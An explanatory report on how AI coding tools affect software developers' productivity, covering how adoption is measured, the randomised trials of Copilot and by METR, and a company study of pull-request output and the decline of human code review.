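# Generative AI and Software Engineers: Productivity, Jobs and the Value of Human-Written Code

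## How software is made and what AI coding tools do

Generative AI coding tools are programs that write, change and test computer code for software developers. They run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and code to predict what comes next. GitHub Copilot, the first such tool to gain wide use, appeared in June 2022 and mostly completed the lines a developer was typing. Four years later, a developer can describe a task in a few sentences and get back a finished change to a program, including tests.

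Economists and software researchers have been trying to measure how AI coding tools affect the speed of software development, the amount and quality of the software produced, and developers' jobs. Their answers differ a good deal. Some of the disagreement is real, but some arises because they measure at different stages, from writing a line of code to having a product that people use.

### From a line of code to a release

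Suppose a small company sells a budgeting app, and its customers want a button that saves a month's spending as a spreadsheet. Someone at the company describes the request in an issue, an entry in the team's shared list of work, and a developer takes it on. She opens the app's code, a set of plain-text files, in an editor made for programming. To add the button, she writes perhaps 120 lines across three files: one draws the screen, another fetches the customer's spending, and the third contains tests, short programs that check whether the other code works.

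As each part starts to work, she records it as a commit, a bundle of related changes with a short description, which the team can undo later if it causes trouble. Most teams track commits with a program named Git, and many store their projects on GitHub, a website for shared code. Each project there has its own repository, which holds the files and their history. She works on a branch, a separate line of development, so the half-finished button does not break the app for her colleagues.

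When the button works, she opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase that others review before it is merged. A colleague reads the code and asks what happens in a month with no spending. The app crashes in that case, so she adds another commit to fix it. The colleague approves, and she merges the pull request into the main version. Customers get the button with the next release, a numbered, packaged version of the app with a list of changes. The release may include a dozen other pull requests. To use the button, customers have to update the app and notice the button is there.

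In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) arrange these steps as a hierarchy that runs from lines to files, commits, pull requests, projects and finally releases. Each step up takes additional work in review, coordination and design. If typing the 120 lines took an hour and everything else took two days, a tool that made the typing instant would save an hour. That is the simplest reason to expect their finding that gains shrink between code and release.

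### Three generations of tools

Autocomplete tools came first. GitHub Copilot uses the code around the cursor to suggest the next few lines, which the developer accepts or ignores. In the example, the developer types the name of a function that turns spending into spreadsheet rows, and the tool suggests the rest of the function. She still chooses the files, runs the tests and writes the commits. Chatbots spread among developers after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Developers typically copied the suggested code into their projects until Copilot and its rival Cursor put a chat window inside the editor in September 2023.

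Coding agents, which came into use in early 2025, work differently. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, define one as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, in pursuit of a goal. The loop is simple:

1. A surrounding program sends the task description to the model.
2. The model's reply may include a request to use a tool, for instance to search the code, edit a file or run the tests.
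3. The program carries out the request, after asking the developer's permission if the settings require it.
4. The program adds the result to the record of the session and sends the whole record back to the model, until a reply marks the task as complete.

For the spreadsheet button, an agent might find the code that stores spending, edit the three files, run the tests, get an error about empty months, correct the code and run the tests again. An autocomplete tool doesn't get this feedback on its suggestions.

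At first, developers mostly supervised these agents in the editor or in a text window beside it, approving changes as they came. Agents that work alone arrived in mid-2025. On 19 May of that year, GitHub introduced an agent that developers can assign an issue to, as they would a colleague. It works on a remote computer, where it makes the changes, runs the tests and opens a draft pull request, so the developer first sees the work when it is ready for review. OpenAI's Codex can do the same. The difference between the two modes is more in how closely the developer watches than in the software, since both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can run either way.

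Demirer and colleagues separate two kinds of help. A tool can make the developer faster at work that she still does herself, or it can produce the work and leave her to check it. Their assignment of tools to stages, slightly simplified, looks like this:

| Stage | Autocomplete tool | Supervised agent | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Speeds up the developer | Produces; developer checks | Produces, with or without a check |
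| Files | No part | Produces; developer checks | Produces, with or without a check |
| Commits | No part | Speeds up the developer | Produces, with or without a check |
| Pull requests | No part | Speeds up the developer | Produces, with or without a check |
| Projects | No part | No part | No part |
| Releases | No part | No part | No part |

People who supervise AI coding agents still do much of the thinking. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 supervised sessions of Claude Code, the company's own coding tool, from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to build, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Each instruction led the agent to take around ten actions. The percentages are rough because an AI model classified the decisions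 by reading transcripts, and the analysis excluded sessions that ran without a person.

AI tools also review code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the company's code before they can merge. Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

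### How far the tools have spread

In surveys from early 2026, about nine in ten professional developers said they regularly used at least one AI tool at work. The figure is plausible but less reliable than it looks. The longest-running series comes from the annual survey of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) lists several cautions about it. Respondents volunteer, and frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the invitation. Until 2025 the survey asked about AI tools "in your development process", but in 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents in the respondent's role at work, and the definition of a professional developer changed in the same year. The series also counts both a person who consults a chatbot once a month and a person who hands most of her work to agents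 as users.

Agent use can be measured more directly from traces in the code. Many agents sign the commits they help write as co-authors, and many projects contain guidance files, which give agents standing instructions about how the project works. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for these traces and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% had adopted coding agents as of 21 February 2026. Younger projects were more likely to have adopted them, but otherwise large and mature projects did so at about the same rate as small ones. The estimate could be too low because developers can turn the signatures off, or too high because a guidance file shows only that someone prepared for an agent. It is also becoming outdated. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

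AI companies report the highest shares. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. That figure covers lines merged into the company's working products. Anthropic considers it conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes machine-generated files that no person typed. In October 2026, the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing gave a figure of over 90% for September. Montoro (2026) notes in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the prospectus does not define a code contribution. Company leaders had already cited 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code, so part of the rise from 80% may come from a change in what was counted.

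The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up development. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert one into the other. If an agent adds 900 lines of tests that no one would otherwise have written to a developer's 100 lines, AI has written 90% of the code but the product has barely changed. The prospectus also put the daily volume of code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic had reported 8 times for the second quarter of 2026, and had said that even this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output from AI, which the company also thought somewhat high.

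### What researchers count as productivity

Researchers have not agreed on a measure that would settle such questions. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 markers of productivity or related concepts, from lines of code to fatigue. A typical study used about five. Even for task completion time, some studies reported seconds or hours, while others reported percentage changes, scores on an agreement scale or interview remarks. Wittig and colleagues concluded that most results can be compared by direction (faster or slower) but not by size.

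Results also depend on how they are measured. Of the results based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measurement. Some questionnaires make it hard to report a negative effect, because a developer who disagrees that AI has improved her productivity may mean that it stayed the same or that it got worse. The reviewers call their statistical tests exploratory because several results often came from one paper, but the gap is wide enough to warrant caution about self-reports.

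Five measures carry most of the literature on output, and the spreadsheet button shows how each can mislead.

**Time per task** is the most direct measure. Timing stops when the developer declares the task finished, so it can miss time later spent on review and repairs. The result also depends on which tasks researchers choose, because AI is better suited to self-contained exercises than to changes deep inside an old program.

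**Commits** are easy to count on GitHub, and they record activity. One developer might add the button in a single commit and another in nine. Agents have made commits an even less consistent unit. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with an agent's help are larger than those made by people alone. The number of commits has also risen sharply. According to Anthropic, GitHub received about a billion in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

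**Merged pull requests** are closer to finished work, because in most teams a second person has accepted the change. Researchers usually report them as throughput, the number each developer gets merged in a given period. But a pull request may fix a spelling mistake or rebuild the payment system, and a team can raise its throughput by splitting work into smaller pieces or reviewing less carefully.

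**Releases** are the versions of software that customers can get. They are infrequent, and each can bundle many changes. A company that publishes a new version every month has twelve releases a year even if its developers double their output, so a count of releases doesn't measure the work that went into them.

**Use**, measured by downloads or ratings, is the closest of the five to value. But it depends on advertising, habit and whether people want the feature, none of which a coding tool changes. Public app stores also leave out software that companies write for their own staff or sell directly to other firms, a gap that Demirer and colleagues acknowledge in their data.

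### Two ways of looking for a cause

If developers who use agents merge more pull requests than those who do not, the agents may have helped, or the busiest developers may have been the first to try them. Researchers have two main ways to tell these explanations apart.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get the AI tool. The two groups then differ only by chance, so a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the tool. The trial measures the average effect of one tool on those people and tasks, often over a few weeks, and the tool may be out of date by the time the results are published. The results can also be misleading if both groups work on the same team. If half the developers get agents and send the other half many more pull requests to review, the second group slows down and the tool looks better than it is. A trial with a few hundred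 developers also can't measure effects on employment across an industry.

A staggered difference-in-differences study compares people who adopt a tool at different times. For example, developers who start using an agent in March might go from 10 merged pull requests a month to 16, while similar developers who don't start until September go from 10 to 12 over the same months. The method attributes 4 of the 6 extra pull requests to the agent, because the other 2 would presumably have come anyway. Such studies can cover many thousands of developers in their ordinary work for years. They assume that the two groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which nobody can fully check. The assumption fails if, for instance, developers install an agent because they are about to start a big project, since the project itself could change their output.

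Demirer and colleagues applied a similar method to more than 100,000 GitHub developers and tried to address its weak point. They matched each adopter to a developer who had been similarly active over the preceding 12 weeks and on the adoption date. They confirmed that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, and they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, where an effect would have been a sign of bias. They drew the comparison developers from the same calendar week one year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-adopters were probably using AI privately. As a result, the estimate can also include the effects of anything else that changed for developers between the two years.

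## Randomised trials of how fast developers work with AI

The first randomised trials of AI coding tools timed developers on a small exercise. In the best known, from 2023, Sida Peng of Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and three co-authors asked developers to write a basic web server (a program that answers requests from browsers) in JavaScript. The developers could see the automatic tests that their server had to pass. Those randomly assigned to use GitHub Copilot finished in 55.8% less time than those without it, according to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026). At that rate, a developer could do more than twice as many such tasks in a day.

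The task suited the tool unusually well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that most software work is nothing like writing a basic web server, and that the model behind Copilot had probably learned from many similar servers. A developer who adds the spreadsheet button to the budgeting app has to understand the app first, and no public example shows how it stores a month's spending.

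In 2024, Elise Paradis and colleagues ran a trial with 96 Google engineers, again on a task the researchers had set. Becker and colleagues report that AI assistance made the engineers about 21% faster. Most small trials of this kind have had positive results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft, reviews the literature and lists a few exceptions, in which developers with AI were no faster or spent considerable time checking its output.

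### Copilot trials at three companies

Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large, anonymous electronics manufacturer each ran a trial of Copilot with their own staff in 2022 and 2023 to decide how widely to adopt it. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. The developers did their ordinary work rather than a set exercise, and the researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week.

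At Microsoft, about half of 1,746 developers received an email in September 2022 inviting them to sign up for Copilot. Only 8.5% did so in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February raised the share to 42.5%, but by then ChatGPT had made AI tools famous and developers in the comparison group were asking for access. Microsoft ended the trial in early May 2023. Accenture's trial involved 320 developers in Southeast Asia and included training, but only about 60% of those with access adopted Copilot. The electronics manufacturer invited all of its 3,054 developers within about six weeks, in random order, so there was little time to compare those who had access with those who did not.

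Low take-up makes the effect of Copilot harder to estimate, because the developers who choose to sign up are not a random group. Cui and colleagues therefore compared developers who were randomly invited to use it with those who were not, and scaled up the difference. Suppose invited developers complete 10% more pull requests than the others, and their rate of Copilot use is 40 percentage points higher. If the invitation affected only those who took up the tool, their gain must have been about 25% (10% divided by 0.4). This scaling also multiplies the noise by 2.5.

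There was a lot of noise to magnify. At Microsoft, developers completed no pull request at all in 63% of the weeks in the data, and at Accenture in 87%. In some weeks, a single developer at Microsoft completed hundreds. The results for the three companies were:

| Company | Change in weekly pull requests | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27.4% | 12.9 | +2% to +53% | 64% |
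| Accenture | +17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to +55% | 30% |
| Electronics manufacturer | +54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to +138% | 6% |
| Combined | +26.1% | 10.3 | +6% to +46% | |

The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically be from the true value if the researchers could run the same trial many times with different developers. An interval of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate would contain the true value in roughly 95% of such trials. Cui and colleagues combined the three results by weighting each by one over its squared standard error, so the manufacturer's result gets little weight even though it had the most developers.

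The combined gain of 26.08%, based on 4,867 developers, is often quoted without its standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. It excludes zero, so Copilot probably helped, but it is too wide for a company to judge whether the tool will pay for the reorganisation that might come with it. Cui and colleagues also describe a second Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after a layoff that hit 42% of the participants. The remaining data showed a fall of 39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial lowers the combined gain to 21%.

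Other measures were less consistent. Commits rose by 13.6%, but the standard error was 10, so the result is compatible with no change. Builds, in which developers turn their code into a working program to see whether it runs, rose by 38%. At Accenture the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. Developers there may have been accepting suggestions and then running builds to see if they worked.

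Newer and more junior staff seem to have gained most. At Microsoft, the only company to supply hire dates and job levels, developers with less than the median time at the company raised their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, while those with more raised it by 8% to 13%. Results by job level were similar. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the longer-serving developers more often stopped using Copilot after trying it, which lowers the estimate for their group. The pattern is plausible because someone who already knows the code has less to learn from a suggestion, but this trial alone is weak evidence for it.

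### METR's trial with experienced developers

Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), an independent group that measures the abilities of AI systems, designed a trial run by Becker and colleagues. They fixed the list of tasks before anyone knew which would allow AI, and they did not rely on counting pull requests, which developers can split into smaller pieces.

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. One participant worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript, and has described the experience on domenic.me.

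Each developer listed real bugs and features that the project needed, none meant to take more than about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none; if not, generative AI was not allowed. The developers recorded their screens and reported the time they spent, including on changes that reviewers requested. Because each developer did both kinds of task, METR could compare developers with themselves and get a usable result from such a small group.

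METR expressed the effect as the percentage change in average task time when AI was allowed, so a negative result would mean that tasks took less time. Over 246 tasks between February and June 2025, the result was +19%, meaning that developers were slower with AI allowed. The AI tools they used were mostly the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The 95% interval ran from +2% to +39%. The raw difference in average times was larger, at 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for that.

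### The gap between felt and measured speed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. The researchers also showed the design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. The economists forecast a reduction of 39%, and the machine-learning experts forecast 38%.

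The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they broadly knew which tasks were long. They were wrong about the difference that AI made, which is harder to judge because nobody does the same task both with and without it, with no memory of the other attempt.

Labelled screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output, and a slightly larger share with no visible activity on screen. Some said AI made the work less tiring. An hour of easy work may feel shorter than 50 minutes of hard work, although Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this explanation unclear.

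Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, attributes part of the misjudgement to inexperience with AI. There is little support for this in the trial data. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they were slowed down about as much as those who had not, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Longer practice might still matter. In any case, the misjudgement is another reason to treat self-reports cautiously. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026, the median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR doubted that the gain was so large.

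### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations, using the recordings, interviews and subsets of the data. They found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so used it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complicated, and developers reported that AI did worse in them.
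- The tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
- Much of what a contributor needs to know about such a project is unwritten, and the AI had no access to it.

These explanations overlap. A developer with five years on a project knows its unwritten rules, so she can often make the right change faster than she can explain it to an AI tool and check the answer. The tool might draft the spreadsheet button in two minutes, but if the draft ignores the project's way of storing dates, she has to find and fix the mistake. The same tool could save a newcomer a morning of reading. This would fit the smaller gains among longer-serving staff at Microsoft, though neither trial had enough people to test the link directly.

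The researchers could also largely rule out several other explanations for the slowdown. It was no smaller among developers who used much the same editor in both conditions. Developers used forbidden AI in only 3 of the 54 recordings the researchers checked. Other ways of measuring time or calculating the effect gave similar results. Most developers used the best models then available.

Nine possible explanations for the slowdown remain unclear. The most important for measuring productivity is that AI may have led people to do more than the task required. Tasks with AI allowed produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. Kwa later calculated, for ten of the developers, that completed tasks with AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines as those without it. The trial understates AI's contribution if those lines were extra tests and useful features, but if they were padding,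 they may also have taken up reviewers' time. Developers who said their tasks had grown in scope saw less slowdown, so growth in scope is an unlikely cause of it.

### What the slowdown does and does not generalise to

Becker and colleagues limited their finding to the developers they studied, who knew large, old projects in depth. They expected AI to help more with new, small projects and unfamiliar code, and they expected better models to change the result even for developers like these. In their early tests on the large, old projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a feature but did not meet the projects' requirements for documentation, tests or style.

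The trial had other limits. Developers knew when they were using AI and reported their own times, although the researchers checked these against recordings. The developers also chose the tasks, which they described as typical but on the short side. Comparisons within the data, such as between familiar and unfamiliar tasks, involve few people, and the researchers warn against reading much into any one of them.

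The trial's sixteen developers also represent few of the settings in which people write software. The forum post *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what might happen if researchers repeated the trial elsewhere, assuming that the effect of AI varies between settings about as much as effects vary between medical and economic trials. On that assumption, a repeat could give anything from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. The exact numbers mean little because the assumption is borrowed from other fields. Even so, the trial's confidence interval of +2% to +39% covers only the uncertainty about these developers and tasks, which leaves out most of the uncertainty about how AI affects other developers.

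### METR's second trial

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, some of whom worked on smaller and newer projects. The developers completed more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. As before, METR randomised each task by coin flip, but many developers were now using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR also cut the pay to $50 an hour.

METR (2026) reported in February that returning developers' tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers' tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR considered the data an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping and thought the true gain was probably larger. Taken at face value, the results show a probable speed-up for the returning developers, whom AI had previously slowed down, and little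 gain for the new ones.

The problem starts with who takes part, before any random assignment. More developers than in the first trial said they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to join. Developers who benefit greatly from agents lose the most by joining, so they are the most likely to be missing.

Developers who took part chose which tasks to submit, and between 30% and 50% told METR they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20, saying, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

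A small example shows what this does to the estimate. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take her 120 minutes by hand. Six are ordinary, and four are well suited to an agent:

| Kind of task | Number | Minutes each without AI | Minutes each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 120 | 108 |
| Suited to an agent | 4 | 120 | 30 |

A developer's ten tasks would take 1,200 minutes without AI and 768 with it, a saving of 36%. Four of the tasks suit an agent. If she holds back three of those from the trial, the remaining seven tasks would take 840 minutes without AI and 678 with it, a saving of 19%. If she holds back all four, the saving on the other six is 10%. The coin flip is still fair, so the trial correctly measures the effect on the tasks she submitted, but they are no longer a fair sample of her work. Recruiting more developers like her would narrow the confidence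 interval around 10% but not move the estimate towards 36%. If a colleague who saves 60% of her time also declines to join, the true average saving for the two is 48%, but the trial still gives 10%.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks that remain in the comparison group are easier, and working by hand looks faster than it is. This problem is more serious in principle than the missing people and tasks, because it undoes the randomisation, but METR judged it less severe.

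Agents also made it hard to record time. A developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while she waits. Suppose two tasks would each take an hour by hand, and she completes both in a single hour by running two agents side by side. If she records an hour for each, the trial shows no gain. If she records 30 minutes for each, it shows a 50% time saving. Developers told METR that they found it difficult to report time in such cases.

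### How large the bias might be

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, but that depends on developers being able to tell where AI helps. If they held back tasks because they wrongly expected AI to save a lot of time, the missing tasks would not be so different from the ones that remain. The first trial gives reason to doubt their judgement, since the developers in it were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

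*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the public data and found that AI reduced time by about 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted saving at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The predictions may therefore have carried some information, but much less than the developers supposed. The estimated reduction for the developer who gained most was 25%.

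TFD then made a rough guess at the effect of the missing work. If half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and they resembled those in the sample with the largest gains, the overall reduction would be about 20%. TFD chose values that leaned towards large gains at each step, did not calculate uncertainty, and did not offer 20% as a best estimate. The calculation is still a useful check because it shows that even quite heavy selection of this kind need not turn 6% into a doubling of speed. It can't rule out a doubling, though, because if the developers who stayed away are unlike anyone who took part, no reanalysis of the data can show how much they gain.

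Part of the selection may also have come from METR cutting its pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers who refused to work without AI for $50 might have agreed to for $150, so their refusal is weaker evidence that AI was saving them a lot of time.

The forum post *Cyborg evals* describes an error in the opposite direction. Engineers who have come to rely on AI may now be slower without it than they used to be, in which case a trial comparing them with and without AI would overstate how much faster they are than engineers were in 2022. Whether this is a bias depends on the question. A company deciding whether to cancel its AI subscriptions needs to know how its staff would manage without AI now, but an economist measuring productivity growth since 2022 needs the old baseline, which is becoming impossible to measure.

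### Trials with newer models

By July 2026 Kwa thought METR could no longer run an ordinary randomised trial because developers preferred to work with AI. METR had already listed several ways round the problem, each with a drawback. It could run shorter trials and pay more. It could assign each developer to work either with or without AI throughout, so that nobody could hold back particular tasks, but more people would refuse to join and the comparison would be less precise. Or it could set everyone the same task, as the 2023 Copilot trial did.

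METR tried a version of this last design in a pilot published on 30 November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes an AI model, meaning that it continues the model's training on new data. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer model, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which METR reports as a speed-up of 1.8 times.

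The design avoids several of the earlier problems. Participants don't choose the task, so they can't withhold it, and nobody has to go back to working by hand because both groups have an AI model. Everyone works toward the same measurable goal, so the researchers can see how soon one group matches the other instead of relying on developers to decide when a job is finished.

The pilot also measured a narrower effect. The factor of 1.8 is the gain from replacing one model with a better one, and it excludes whatever Opus 4.6 had added over working without AI. It comes from a single task with a clear score, in which a model can try many changes and immediately check whether the program runs faster. Few tasks in maintaining a browser engine have such a score. METR published the pilot as a research note, which goes through less review than its papers, and presents it mainly as a test of the method.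 Still, 1.8 times is a large difference between two models, and estimates from early or even late 2025 are a poor guide to what developers can do with current tools.

Even a perfect trial of speed would not capture how agents have changed what developers choose to work on. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates the gain on the tasks people did before AI, the gain on those they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. These gains can be very different. Kwa gives the example of colleagues who use AI to build a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, which they would never have made by hand. If the diagram would have taken ten hours and an agent makes it in half an hour, the speed-up on that task is 20 times, but the diagram may be worth very little. A trial restricted to old tasks would miss the diagram, along with any new work that was worth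 doing. To find out what developers now produce with agents when they choose their own work, researchers have mostly had to use the records of companies and software projects.

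## Output, code review and quality inside companies and projects

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed the engineering staff a target of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024, before most of the developers used AI, to April 2026, when AI tools were writing most of their code.

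### A company that ordered a doubling

The developers reached the target, but slowly. From January to April 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. April 2026 was the tenth month after the email, and output had not come close to double before then. A change in staff does not explain the rise, because the 246 developers who were active at both ends of the period increased their output by 2.15 times. (The researchers mostly counted pull requests opened, since merging also depends on reviewers. On the company's own measure, the increase was 2.31 times.)

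The unnamed company offered unusually good conditions for using AI tools. It paid for them without limiting how many people used them or how much, and it had many new repositories. He and colleagues therefore consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

Spending on AI rose much faster than output. The company spent $42 per developer on Claude Code in July 2025 and $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold over the same period, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. This figure excludes the cost of Cursor, which the company also used, and the time people spent reviewing code.

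### Isolating the effect of AI

Output could have doubled for many reasons, including the target itself. The researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences regression, and their preferred version explains a developer's monthly output with four terms:

*log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + month's general level + 0.11 if she uses AI + 0.025 × log(1 + lines AI has written for her so far)*

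The first term gives each developer her own starting point, so the regression never compares a prolific developer with a slow one. This matters because early adopters were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they used AI. The second term removes anything that raised or lowered everyone's output in the same month, such as a holiday. If every developer responded to the email by splitting work into smaller pieces, raising all counts by 10%, the estimated effect of AI would include only what its users gained beyond that 10%.

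The last two terms measure the effect of AI. Because the equation uses logarithms, the 0.11 for starting to use AI means that output rose by about 12% (e^0.11 ≈ 1.12). At the level of use in April 2026, the fourth term added another 0.27, for a total of 0.38, or 1.46 times the output without AI. A developer who used to open 20 pull requests a month would open about 22 after starting to use AI and 29 at the April 2026 level of use.

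The fourth term is less certain than the third. Productive developers ship more code and so accumulate more AI-written lines, and He and colleagues treat this part of the gain as an association. Because of the logarithm, early use counts most, and each doubling of the accumulated lines goes with only about 1.7% more pull requests. The average gain did not rise steadily. It was 32% three months after adoption, 27% after six and 41% after nine. How heavily people used AI made a bigger difference. The top quarter of users opened about three times as many pull requests as they would have without it, average users 5% to 26% more, and light users no more than before. Some of the heaviest users, though, may have used AI a lot because they had a lot of work to do.

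Developers who had not yet adopted AI are a reasonable comparison group, because they faced the same target and their output had followed a similar trend before their colleagues started using AI. But the size of the effect depends on how strictly the researchers chose the comparison group. The table shows four estimates that treat the whole effect as a single average step:

| Method | Change in monthly pull requests | Statistically significant? |
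|---|---|---|
| One shared shift after the email | +42% | Yes |
| Separate allowance for each calendar month | +22% | Yes |
| Imputation, using only developers not yet on AI | +14% | Borderline |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna, using only developers not yet on AI | +18% | No |

By early 2026 almost everyone had adopted AI, so the two strictest methods rely on comparisons with a small group whose output was also rising. Some of that group were using AI too. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use of Cursor or Claude Code, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as written by AI.

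The remaining difference, between 1.46 times and 2.09 times, is growth that reached all developers at once, mostly in early 2026. Some of it may be due to AI, through better models that everyone used, automatic reviewers or tools missing from the logs, and some may have nothing to do with AI. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09, and that they cannot narrow this range with their data.

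### Whether the extra pull requests were real work

An announced target gives developers a reason to raise the number without doing more work, for example by splitting it into smaller pull requests. But the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers also did not pad the count with routine maintenance. At the April 2026 level of AI use, the regression gives 2.1 times as many new features per developer and 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

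Longer hours explain a little of the gain. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month after adoption, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

These checks are good evidence against gaming, but they don't show how valuable the additional code was. Longer pull requests may contain wordier code, and a bug fix may repair an old fault or one that an AI tool recently introduced. The researchers also sorted pull requests by their titles, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do.

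### Who gained

Junior and senior developers at the company gained by similar amounts. Starting to use AI raised output by 27% for ordinary individual contributors, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for staff engineers, the next grade up, but the differences were not statistically significant. Managers gained most, at 86%, probably because people who had been writing little code began to write some again. That figure is based on only 42 managers.

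The gains varied more with the age of the code. AI use raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. That fits METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers working on large, mature projects. But the company's newer repositories also used more modern programming languages and frameworks, so the age of the code may not be the cause.

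The researchers also found no significant increase in AI users' lead over non-users after any of three releases of stronger Anthropic models. This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because only 36 developers had a month without AI after the last release, in February 2026, which left few non-users for comparison.

### Twice the load on each reviewer

The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, partly because more people were contributing. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company dealt with this mostly by having AI tools do the reviewing:

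| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. In the budgeting app example, a colleague who asks what happens in a month with no spending may find the crash, but one with ten more requests waiting may approve the code without checking.

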